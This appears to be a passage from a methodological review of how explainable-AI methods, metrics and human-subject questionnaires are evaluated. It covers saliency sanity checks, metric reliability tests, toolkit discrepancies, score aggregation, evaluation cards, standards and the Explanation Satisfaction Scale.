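Comparing two methods that should give the same result works well for finding errors in code. Interventional TreeSHAP and an exhaustive interventional Shapley calculation must agree if they explain the same output with the same background rows, so if they don't, at least one implementation is wrong.

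Some disagreements remain after all four steps. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$ at (1, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns 1/3 to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Both calculations are exact and explain the same change in output, but they divide the joint effect by different rules, so extra computation will not reconcile them.

The procedure is less helpful for people who must act on the explanations. A loan officer who sees two different "most important" features still needs to know which one to use, even if mismatched settings explain the difference. The protocol should settle this in advance by stating the question and specifying a method that fits it.

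Agreement between explanation methods also needs careful interpretation. Jang and Jo applied six methods to one heart recording and a model that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Four highlighted the region of the P-wave, which is often weak or absent in this condition, while Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM++ highlighted other regions. Jang and Jo conclude from the agreement that the model relies on the P-wave. But Guided Grad-CAM builds on Grad-CAM, and SmoothGrad averages plain gradients, so these four are closer to two related pairs than to four independent methods. Altering the P-wave and measuring the change in the model's output would be a more direct test.

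### Checking re-implemented methods

A benchmark cannot reliably evaluate a method using a faulty implementation of it. Recourse Bench, Ahmed and colleagues' benchmark for counterfactual methods, therefore checks its implementations against the original papers. It labels 18 of the 27 methods "reproducible", but this means only that the original code and data were available, not that the results matched.

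For each method, Ahmed and colleagues extract the main claims from its paper and classify them as qualitative or quantitative. They do not check mathematical proofs, because running code cannot confirm them. They test the quantitative claims and mark each as verified, partially verified or unverified. Only three methods, APAS, CFVAE and ProPlace, had all their tested claims verified. Each of the other 24 had at least one partially verified claim.

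The label "partially verified" covers very different amounts of evidence. For Argumentative Ensembling, 170 of 198 numbers came within 15 per cent of the originals. For Feature Tweak, whose original data are proprietary, the evidence is an artificial test in which the method reversed all three decisions it was given. Readers should therefore check the individual logs before relying on the label.

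Across the 15 methods whose logs include this count, 517 of 725 numbers, or 71 per cent, fall within that 15 per cent margin. This total depends heavily on Argumentative Ensembling, which accounts for more than a quarter of the numbers. If each method counts equally, the average is 67 per cent.

| Method | Numbers within 15 per cent | Mean coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| CFVAE | 32 of 32 | 0.001 |
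| APAS | 57 of 58 | 0.007 |
| ProPlace | 18 of 20 | 0.040 |
| Argumentative Ensembling | 170 of 198 | 0.060 |
| DiverseDist | 57 of 132 | 0.272 |
| CFRL | 3 of 7 | 0.598 |

The last column uses the corrected coefficient of variation. A reproduced score 15 per cent above the original gives a coefficient of about 0.11. APAS's only failure was a value of 0.068 where the paper had 0.093, which gives 0.247. If one score is zero and the other is not, the coefficient is always 1.591, however small the difference. The maximum is exactly 1.591 in five of the logs, so a high maximum may reflect a tiny difference from zero. Reporting the absolute difference as well would make such cases easy to recognise.

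A faithful copy of a method can still perform badly in a new setting. The copy of CFVAE matched all 32 original results on the Adult income data. On COMPAS, it reversed every unfavourable decision by a linear model, but only 38 per cent of those by a neural network. Ahmed and colleagues tested at most 50 cases per configuration, so a success rate of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. They repeated the sampling with four seeds on COMPAS and found little variation, but the main results for the other datasets come from single runs.

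## How are the metrics themselves tested, and how are scores combined into a ranking?

A benchmark can run every explanation method correctly and still produce a bad ranking if its metric is flawed. Psychologists who design tests call a measurement valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results under similar conditions. A metric that gave every explanation of a loan denial a faithfulness score of 0.7 would be reliable but useless, because it couldn't distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

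Directly testing a metric's validity requires known correct explanations, which nobody has for most trained models. Researchers have therefore mostly tested whether metrics are reliable, or whether they give low scores to explanations that are obviously bad.

### Explanations that ought to fail

An explanation that doesn't depend on the model can't be a good explanation of it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test explanation methods, not metrics, in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new heatmaps with the original ones. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed,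 while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed.

The verdict on Integrated Gradients depended on the similarity measure. Once the top layers were randomised, the rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero for signed attributions, but with absolute values the heatmaps still looked similar. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the data. Guided Backpropagation passed too when each image contained two objects and only one of them determined the label. A protocol that includes a randomisation check should therefore fix both the task and the similarity measure.

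Researchers can test a metric by giving it worthless explanations and checking whether it ranks them last. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) tested 14 metrics this way in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, using nine real explanation methods and three dummy ones, such as random heatmaps. The dummies exposed weaknesses in the metrics' rankings. Some pairs of metrics also correlated so strongly that using both may be redundant.

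An edge detector is a harder test of a metric than random noise, because it marks the outlines in a picture and so produces plausible heatmaps without using the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) included one when they tested the area over the perturbation curve on CIFAR-10. When they removed the least important pixels first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition got the best scores. Gradient times input ranked last, although it had ranked highest when they removed the most important pixels first and replaced them with the mean colour.

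They suggest two reasons for the reversal. First, edge detectors give low importance to large areas of one colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information. Second, gradient times input gives some pixels negative importance, so the program removes these first, but the network was already more than 99 per cent confident on 59 per cent of the images, which left little room for its confidence to rise. On the 1,600 images where confidence was at most 80 per cent, the methods with negative values did better than a random order.

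### Agreement between images

Tomsett and colleagues also borrowed tests of reliability from psychology. They treated each image as a judge that ranks the explanation methods, and measured the judges' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the metric ranks the methods identically on every image and about 0 if the rankings are random. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, but it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank varied less than those of the real methods. For a metric that correlates attributions with the effect of changing single pixels, alpha was between 0.04 and 0.18.

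The average ranking can be right even when alpha is low. Suppose one method leads another by 0.05 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.40 across images. With 10,000 images, the standard error of the lead is only 0.004, so the lead is almost certainly not due to chance. But if the differences follow a normal distribution, the leading method scores higher on only 55 per cent of individual images. It would be the better choice for explaining thousands of decisions, but the benchmark would be of little help in choosing a method to explain one applicant's denial.

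A low alpha also doesn't show that the metric is at fault, since a method may really be more faithful on some images than on others. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and present their results to illustrate that metrics can be unreliable. Later work adopted their approach. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses the same kinds of reliability test, and *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes changing how the classifier is trained to raise alpha. Changing the training may suit a benchmark, but not an audit of a model that has already been trained.

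### Small and large disturbances

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) introduced MetaQuantus in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. This program tests a metric by disturbing the input or the model's weights. The metric's scores should stay about the same after a minor disturbance, which leaves the predicted class unchanged, and get worse after a disruptive one, which changes the class. For images, a minor disturbance might add noise between −0.001 and 0.001 to each pixel, and a disruptive one might add noise between 0 and 1.

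MetaQuantus computes four numbers between 0 and 1 and averages them:

1. The similarity of the scores before and after minor disturbances, measured by the average p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test.
2. The difference between the scores before and after disruptive disturbances, measured as one minus that average p-value.
3. The share of explanation methods that keep their rank after minor disturbances.
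4. The share of scores that get worse after disruptive disturbances.

The table gives results on ImageNet for one of the two kinds of disturbance. Pixel-Flipping is similar to Deletion, and Complexity measures how widely an attribution spreads importance across features.

| Metric | Scores hold (minor) | Scores move (disruptive) | Ranks hold (minor) | Scores worsen (disruptive) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
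| Pixel-Flipping | 0.515 | 1.000 | 0.719 | 0.863 | 0.774 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.497 | 0.586 | 0.329 | 0.546 | 0.490 |
| Complexity | 0.221 | 0.792 | 1.000 | 0.122 | 0.534 |

The experiment ranked three explanation methods, so a random reshuffle would leave a third of the ranks unchanged on average. Faithfulness correlation left 32.9 per cent of ranks unchanged after minor disturbances, no better than chance, even though these disturbances were too small to change the model's prediction. The ranking from the complexity metric never changed after a minor disturbance, but only 12 per cent of its scores got worse after a disruptive one.

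The averages are easy to misread. If a minor disturbance adds only random variation to the scores, the p-values will be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. Most of the ImageNet values in the first column are close to 0.5, so in practice a good metric can't reach an overall score of 1. The p-values also depend on the number of test inputs, because a large sample makes even a tiny shift statistically significant.

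A more basic problem is that scores should not always get worse. If the model is linear and the explanation is its gradient, infidelity is exactly zero whatever the weights are, even if they are random, because the gradient always predicts the change in output correctly. MetaQuantus would rate infidelity lower because its score did not change, although zero is correct for both the original and the random weights. Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric need not be valid, and they tested only image classifiers. MetaQuantus is therefore better at finding unstable metrics than at confirming that a metric is good.

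More recent tests, such as F-Fidelity's test with degraded explanations, use cases where the correct answer, or at least the correct order, is known. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) constructs correct explanations for individual predictions on tabular and time-series data, and proposes this as an alternative to testing the metrics. Metrics for other kinds of explanation also need testing. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) runs sanity checks on metrics for written descriptions of what a neuron responds to, after finding that papers choose different metrics without theoretical justification.

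Using one fixed answer per input can still mislead because it rewards methods for giving the same explanation of every model that makes the same prediction, as *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) points out. A simple test of a faithfulness metric would use two loan models that make the same prediction, one based on income and the other on rent. The metric should score "income" higher for the first model and "rent" higher for the second.

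### Toolkit settings

Most teams compute metrics with a software toolkit, but naming the toolkit and the metric isn't enough to identify the calculation. Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, surveyed 17 toolkits and compared implementations of Infidelity, a metric for which lower scores are better. They chose it because it had the most implementations. They explained one image of a handwritten digit with three methods and computed Infidelity with each implementation's default settings.

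| Implementation | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

Le and colleagues attribute the differences to the default perturbations. All four programs ranked the methods in the same order, though the test used only one image. The size of the gaps between methods varied between programs. GradientShap's infidelity was 29 per cent higher than that of Integrated Gradients in the original code and 3 per cent higher in Quantus. Le and colleagues advise against comparing values from different toolkits and recommend reporting the toolkit's version and all settings.

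Quantus, which they considered the most comprehensive toolkit, leaves many of these settings to the user, including the removal baseline, how many features to remove at each step, the number and size of random disturbances, and whether to normalise the attributions or take their absolute values. Sometimes the user also has to adapt the data, and another team would need to know how in order to reproduce the scores. To use Selectivity, which Quantus implements only for images, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, reformatted each table row as an image with one pixel per feature.

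### Twenty metrics on the same explanations

LATEC, presented in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), is the largest comparison of metrics so far. It covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics: 11 for faithfulness, six for stability and three for complexity. It uses three datasets of photographs and other flat images, three of three-dimensional medical scans, and three of point clouds, which represent an object's surface as a set of points. Each dataset is paired with three network designs. Some methods work only on some networks or data, which leaves 7,560 combinations. Klein and colleagues published all 326,790 heatmaps and 378,000 scores, so others can reanalyse the results without running the models.

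They found that metrics for the same property often disagree. For each method, they tested whether its ranks varied less between metrics than random ranks would. The ranks of Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP on images varied less than random ranks in a large majority of cases. For four other methods, including Occlusion and DeepLIFT, this was true in only about 27 per cent of cases. How much the metrics disagreed hardly depended on the dataset or the network design.

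This leaves a lot of room for selective reporting. On images, LRP Attention, a method for transformers (a type of network that uses attention), ranked first of 17 on Pixel-Flipping, Region Perturbation and ROAD, but 16th on faithfulness correlation and another removal metric, IROF, and last on sufficiency. Depending on which three of these metrics it reported, a paper could truthfully present LRP Attention as the most faithful method or as one of the least faithful.

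Klein and colleagues propose an evaluation scheme that uses all the metrics:

1. For each metric, dataset and network, take the median of the method's standardised scores over the inputs.
2. Average these medians over the datasets and networks.
3. Rank the methods separately on each metric.
4. Report each method's mean rank, median rank and the standard deviation of its ranks.

The standard deviation shows disagreement that an average would hide. LRP Attention has a mean faithfulness rank of 7.5 on images with a standard deviation of 6.0, while DeepLIFT SHAP has a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 3.1. No method did well on every property and kind of data, but Expected Gradients was consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability. None of the 18 earlier studies that Klein and colleagues reviewed had tested it.

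A ranking that combines many metrics still depends on which ones are chosen, because related metrics count several times. On the medical scans, faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate and monotonicity gave all 17 methods identical ranks. Most of these ranks also follow the order of the methods in the results table, so the three metrics may barely have distinguished between the methods. Across all 11 faithfulness metrics, LRP Attention has a better mean rank (6.2) than Expected Gradients (7.0). If the three identical rankings are counted only once, Expected Gradients moves ahead, with a mean rank of 6.1 compared with 7.3 for LRP Attention.

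Agreement between metrics can also be misleading. The three complexity metrics hardly disagreed, but Klein and colleagues found it counter-intuitive that they rated Grad-CAM's compact, blurry regions as more complex than scattered pixels. All three metrics treat each pixel separately and ignore whether the important pixels are adjacent. Klein and colleagues recommend new metrics or careful studies with people to assess complexity.

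### Five metrics on tables

Pereira and colleagues ran a similar test on tabular data. They applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation to three types of model on 32 datasets and scored the explanations on five metrics. Feature Ablation replaces one feature at a time with its mean and uses the change in output as that feature's attribution. The table shows mean scores for models with an F1-score (a measure of classification accuracy) between 90 and 95 per cent, on inputs that all the models classified correctly.

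| Metric | Better | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | High | 0.129 | 0.283 | **0.824** |
| Selectivity | Low | 0.538 | 0.571 | **0.530** |
| Average sensitivity | Low | **0.181** | 1.362 | 0.641 |
| Maximum sensitivity | Low | **0.172** | 2.592 | 3.531 |
| Complexity | Low | 3.572 | 3.815 | **2.066** |

LIME was the most stable method and the least faithful. Feature Ablation's large lead on the faithfulness estimate is weak evidence in its favour, because that metric also changes features one at a time and compares the attributions with the changes in output. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. On Selectivity, which removes features cumulatively, Feature Ablation's lead almost disappears.

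LIME's maximum sensitivity is lower than its average sensitivity, which is impossible if both are measured over the same set of disturbed inputs. The two metrics must have used different disturbances or settings, so a reader can't treat them as the typical and worst cases of one experiment. The study also used at most five correctly classified and five wrongly classified inputs per class, sampled once with one random seed. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but doesn't show how much the scores would change with other inputs.

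### From several scores to one ranking

A team with trustworthy scores for several properties may still want to choose a single best method. Suppose three explanation methods have the following scores, from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Method | Faithfulness | Stability | Equal weights | Double weight on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | **0.70** |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | **0.65** | 0.63 |
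| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

If faithfulness gets a weight of $w$ and stability a weight of $1-w$, the totals are

$$A = 0.3 + 0.6w, \qquad B = 0.7 - 0.1w, \qquad C = 0.6 - 0.1w.$$

A beats B whenever $w$ is above 4/7, or about 0.57. A team that sees the scores before choosing $w$ can therefore make either method win with a weight that sounds reasonable. C can never win, because B is better on both properties.

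Teams also choose how to rescale the scores. Many rescale each property so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. With equal weights, B then scores 0.63 and A 0.50. Adding a poor method, D, with a faithfulness of 0.5 and a stability of 0, extends the stability scale downward, so A's stability no longer counts as 0. A's total rises to 0.71 while B's stays at 0.63, so a method that nobody would use changes the winner. Fixed scales avoid this, as long as the team chooses them before it sees the scores.

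Weights are appropriate when the team can justify them by the intended use. A lender preparing legally required notices might give faithfulness most of the weight, since a stable but false reason would break the rules. A minimum standard is sometimes easier to defend than a weight. For example, the team could require stability of at least 0.5 and then choose the most faithful of the remaining methods, which would be B. But Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics have clear thresholds for a good explanation, so the team would usually have to justify its own.

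If no weights are defensible, the team can list the undominated methods. A method is dominated if another is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Here the list contains A and B. The list leaves the trade-off to the reader and can't be manipulated through weights, but it depends on which metrics the team includes. In Pereira and colleagues' table, all three methods are undominated, but Kernel SHAP is on the list only because its maximum sensitivity is lower than Feature Ablation's. With 20 metrics, nearly every method would be undominated and the list would be of little use. The protocol should therefore name a few metrics and give a reason for each.

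Some recent software keeps the scores separate by default. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) introduces an index of how consistent explanations are, with one score for each kind of consistency and an optional summary score. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for text classifiers that reports faithfulness, plausibility and complexity separately. In the paper's test on film reviews, DeepLIFT did best overall on faithfulness, SHAP on plausibility and Integrated Gradients on complexity, so the overall winner would have depended on how the three properties were weighted.

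### How certain is a rank?

B's lead of 0.05 over A with equal weights may be due to chance. Suppose the team tested 400 inputs and the difference between the two methods' scores varies across inputs with a standard deviation of 0.40. The standard error is then 0.02, and a 95 per cent interval for the lead runs from about 0.01 to 0.09. The whole interval is above zero, so B seems to be ahead.

But this treats the trained model as fixed. If the team trained five models with different seeds, and the true lead varies between such models with a standard deviation of 0.04, that adds a standard error of $0.04/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.018$. The combined standard error is about 0.027, and the interval now just includes zero. Testing more inputs wouldn't reduce the error from the models. For a claim about one deployed model, though, the narrower interval is the right one.

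Rankings of many methods need a simulation, such as a bootstrap:

1. Draw as many trained models as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each model, draw inputs in the same way, keeping the scores of all methods for an input together.
3. Recompute the entire ranking, including any rescaling and weighting.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range of ranks for each method.

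With only five models, the result will be rough, but it is still more informative than a rank alone. If a method ranks second with a range from first to sixth, there is not enough evidence that it is better than the method ranked fifth. The range measures sampling error, whereas the standard deviation in LATEC's scheme measures disagreement between metrics, so a protocol that uses several metrics should report both.

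### Evaluation cards and gaming

In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (May 2026), Gipiškis and Kurasova proposed a standard form, the XAI Evaluation Card, to accompany any paper that introduces a metric. They modelled it on model cards, which describe a trained model's performance and intended uses. The card has twelve fields in four sections, and they filled one in for the Deletion metric.

| Section | What the authors state | Entry for Deletion, in brief |
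|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, target properties, level of evaluation | Faithfulness; functionally-grounded |
| Scope and context | Models and data covered, assumptions | Attributions for images and text; the removal baseline must not break the model artificially |
| Implementation and validation | Code, tests of the metric, gaming risk, known failures | Public code; very sensitive to the baseline; can mislead when features are correlated |
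| Relationships and limitations | Related metrics, rule for disagreements, limitations | Similar to comprehensiveness; should not be used alone |

In the most original field, on gaming risk, authors have to describe how an explanation method could get a good score without giving better explanations. For Deletion, for example, a method could give high ranks to pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, which lowers the model's confidence whether or not those pixels mattered to the prediction.

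A metric can favour a method even without such tricks. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* notes that, with a suitable perturbation, the prediction gap on important features can reproduce SHAP or LIME exactly and so give either a perfect score. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn that researchers can also adjust a metric's settings until they get the result they want, or optimise explanations for the metric in a way that reduces accuracy. Writing down the settings in advance prevents the first problem. To guard against the second, a team could tune its method on one metric and report the result on another that removes features differently.

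A rule for handling disagreements between metrics is also useful if a team writes it in advance. The example gives Deletion priority over Insertion when the purpose is to find features the model needs, as in a safety audit. Setting this priority in advance prevents the team from switching to Insertion after seeing a bad Deletion score.

However, the filled-in card would not let another team reproduce a Deletion score. It lists zeros, mean values and blurring as possible removal baselines but doesn't choose one or give the number of steps. The form also has no field for whether high or low scores are good, and the example treats a high Deletion score as good, contrary to the usual definition. Dhaini and colleagues avoid this confusion by marking the direction next to every metric's name.

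Gipiškis and Kurasova's card requires no particular metric, level of evaluation or test. They argue that explanations vary too much for a single standard, and that a short form is more likely to be adopted. They suggest starting with workshops and adding the card to conferences' existing reproducibility checklists. The card could make it much easier to find a metric's assumptions and learn where it fails. But two teams could fill in identical cards for the Deletion metric and still compute different numbers, so an evaluation protocol also needs the full metric specification, whether higher or lower scores are better, the toolkit version and every setting.

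### Official standards

No official standard currently prescribes a metric for explanations. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, but it sets no metric, minimum score or test procedure. Seth and Sankarapu argue that the lack of standard metrics makes compliance hard to demonstrate. The European standards meant to support the Act cover subjects such as transparency and human oversight, but the European Commission's request for them does not list explanation quality as a separate subject.

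The international specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, describes approaches to explainability and advises when to use them. IEEE 2894 is a guide to the architecture of explainable AI systems, and IEEE guides offer options rather than requirements. If a lender says it followed either document, readers therefore still don't know how it scored its explanations.

An official metric would make scores easier to compare and harder to manipulate, but choosing one now would be premature because a tiny disturbance can make a widely used faithfulness metric rank methods no more consistently than chance. Standards bodies could more safely start by standardizing how settings are reported and publishing test cases, such as edge detectors and linear models with known coefficients, that any proposed metric would have to pass.

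## What must be fixed about the questions and tasks put to people?

To test whether a loan officer understands an explanation, a team needs an elicitation instrument, which is a questionnaire, quiz or behavioural task that draws a measurable response from a participant. Its wording and scoring affect the results, much as the removal baseline affects a faithfulness score.

### Understanding, satisfaction, trust and reliance

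Stumpf and colleagues distinguish between what people report about themselves and what researchers can observe. The main quantities are:

| Quantity | Type of evidence | Example with the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | Self-report | The officer agrees with "I understand how the model decides" |
| Actual understanding | Answers that can be right or wrong | The officer predicts the model's decision on a new application |
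| Satisfaction | Self-report | The officer agrees that the explanation has enough detail |
| Trust | Self-report | The officer agrees that the model is dependable |
| Reliance | Behaviour | The officer changes a decision after seeing the model's |

People can score high on one of these and low on another. An officer may feel sure that the model depends mostly on income when it actually depends on debt. Another may understand the model better after learning that it uses postcodes, but trust it less. A third may distrust the model and follow it anyway because checking every case takes too long. Stumpf and colleagues therefore treat reliance as a possible sign of trust, not proof. They recommend measuring both perceived and actual understanding because the gap between them shows whether people are overconfident or underconfident.

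Separate questions may not measure separate qualities. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations in 30 scenarios. When they were satisfied, they usually also gave high ratings for feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust. These qualities may occur together, but people may also form one general impression and repeat it in every answer. The rating labelled "understandability" was only about the explanation's phrasing and was mainly meant to identify participants with poor English. A reader who saw only the label could easily mistake it for a measure of whether people understood the model.

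### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced the widely used Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. Participants rate eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). In brief, the statements are:

1. From the explanation, I understand how the system works.
2. The explanation is satisfying.
3. It has sufficient detail.
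4. It seems complete.
5. It tells me how to use the system.
6. It is useful to my goals.
7. It shows me how accurate the system is.
8. It lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to.

Item 1 measures perceived understanding and item 8 is partly about trust, so averaging all eight items mixes several of the quantities in the table above. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system. A later version of their work, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), warns that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is fragmentary or wrong.

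Hoffman and colleagues started with nine items and asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers to judge them. Each judge rated each item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The usual way to summarise such judgements is the content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975:

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2},$$

where $N$ is the number of judges and $n_e$ is the number who call the item essential. If 8 of 10 judges do so, the ratio is $(8-5)/5 = 0.6$. It is 0 if half of them do and −1 if none do.

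Hoffman and colleagues counted "useful" together with "essential", which is much more lenient than Lawshe's definition. If four of ten judges call an item essential, four call it useful and two call it unnecessary, the item scores −0.2 by Lawshe's definition but 0.6 when both favourable answers count. Even so, the average was only 0.43 among judges with doctorates, compared with 0.60 among computer scientists. They cite 0.50 as the critical value but accept the lower average because they had a relatively large group of judges. They dropped one item, about irrelevant details, because many judges found it confusing.

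The ratio measures whether experts consider an item relevant, not how users interpret it or whether they rate better explanations higher. Most of the experts here develop or study AI systems, and only three identified themselves as psychologists. The first item they judged was about understanding the explanation, but the first item in the final scale is about understanding the system. An applicant can understand the sentence "your debt counted heavily against you" without understanding how the model works.

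Hoffman and colleagues then measured internal consistency, or how strongly the items vary together, with Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right).$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ across participants, and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of their total scores. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. When people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others, the total varies more and alpha rises. Researchers commonly accept values above 0.7, and Hoffman and colleagues report 0.86.

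A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures what its name suggests. Eight paraphrases of "I like this explanation" would probably get a very high alpha, whatever the researchers called the scale. A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure only one thing. Suppose four items correlate at 0.8 with one another, another four do the same, and the two groups are uncorrelated. If all eight have the same variance, alpha is still 0.81.

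The only test of whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones had eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at one institute. They rated good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions. The bad ones were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. The good ones scored higher (42.75 compared with 30.00), but the difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level.

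Some of the published numbers can't be right as printed. The highest possible total for eight five-point items is 40, so a mean of 42.75 suggests that the volunteers used all nine original items or a different scoring rule. The F statistic of 0.455 doesn't match the reported p-value of less than 0.08, though 4.55 would. An average correlation of 0.71 between eight items would imply an alpha of about 0.95, not the reported 0.86. These may be reporting errors, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that the scale "is valid".

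### Different questions under the same name

Later studies have used the scale with different wording. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer et al., 2025) used a German translation to compare a visual explanation of image classifiers with plain accuracy figures. *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo et al., 2026) gave the scale to 20 users of a tool for training models without programming.

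| | Hoffman and colleagues | Newen and colleagues | Abarca and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | "I understand how" it works | "I know how" it works | "I understand how" it works |
| Item 6 | Useful "to my goals" | Useful "to my goals" | Useful "for the intended goals" |
| Item 8 | When to trust and not trust the system | "How trustworthy the learner is" | When to trust and not trust the model |
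| Object of the ratings | One explanation | One explanation | "The explanations", from three methods |
| Alpha | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The change to item 8 in the 2025 study could affect its main comparison. People can use an accuracy of 90 per cent to judge how trustworthy a classifier is overall, but not to find the one answer in ten that is wrong. Accuracy figures may therefore score higher on the new item than on the original. Newen and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction between the 96 people who saw only the figures and the 100 who rated the visual explanation (p = 0.248). The original item might have given the visual explanation an advantage, although one item out of eight would probably not have changed the overall result.

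In the 2026 study, each participant gave one set of ratings for three explanation methods together. Someone who found SHAP confusing but liked the other two could only give a compromise rating, so the scores can't show which method was most satisfying. The change from "my goals" to "the intended goals" is easier to defend, because participants in a test may have no goals of their own for the model, but it requires them to guess what someone else wants to achieve.

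The similar alphas don't make these versions comparable. Alpha describes how the answers within one study vary together, so two differently worded questionnaires can have the same value. An alpha of 0.74 from 20 people is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 under the usual assumptions.

Even the developers of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale changed it. The version in *Measures for explainable AI* uses "know" in item 1 and omits the item on when to trust the system, which leaves seven items instead of eight. If someone rates that item 2 and every other item 4, the average is 3.75 with eight items and 4.00 with seven. A paper that cites only "the Explanation Satisfaction Scale" could have used either version.

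*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) used the same seven statements with a seven-point response scale but credited them to Nauta and colleagues' list of twelve properties. A team that looked up that reference would not learn which questionnaire to use. Converting the scores afterwards doesn't fully solve the mismatch between response scales. A 4 on the five-point scale converts to 5.5 on the seven-point scale, which no participant could have chosen.

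Averages from these studies should not go into one ranking. Comparisons within each study are safer, and researchers can compare results for individual items across studies where the wording stayed the same. Teams should therefore publish the answers to every item, not just the average.

### Newer scales and independent tests

Several newer questionnaires have been developed more thoroughly, but they measure different things. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) measures how well people think they understand a model's features. For example, loan applicants will usually understand "income", but "character" could mean many things. The paper provides an eight-item scale for numerical features and a nine-item scale for categorical ones.

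Rossberg and colleagues refined the items through expert interviews, two focus groups and a pilot with 89 people, then collected answers from 1,440 participants. They used factor analysis, which tests whether the answers fall into the expected groups, and found two groups, or factors, in each scale. This is far stronger evidence about a scale's structure than eight volunteers can provide, but the scores still measure only perceived understanding. They also concern features before anyone has trained a model, so they can't replace a rating of an explanation.

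Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024) designed the scale in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* for systems that give several explanations, for instance in a conversation. They took 33 items from earlier instruments, including all eight satisfaction items, and added seven about interaction. They then removed duplicates and reworded the rest, which left 32 items for experts to judge. The scale covers learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement. It suits a chatbot that answers an applicant's follow-up questions better than a notice with a single reason. The TechTra scales, by Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, measure how transparent people find a technology and how much transparency they want.

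Translation can also change a scale. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) adapted the System Causability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire about explanations, by removing one item after experts gave it a low content validity ratio and rewording three others. The Italian total therefore covers nine items and can't be compared directly with the original total.

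Independent tests have concentrated on trust. The most common trust questionnaire in AI research dates from 2000 and was not designed for AI. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested it in a preregistered online experiment (*To Trust or Distrust AI*, 2025). An earlier version of the study, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), describes how they compared a model of the answers in which all the items measure trust with one in which trust and distrust are separate factors.

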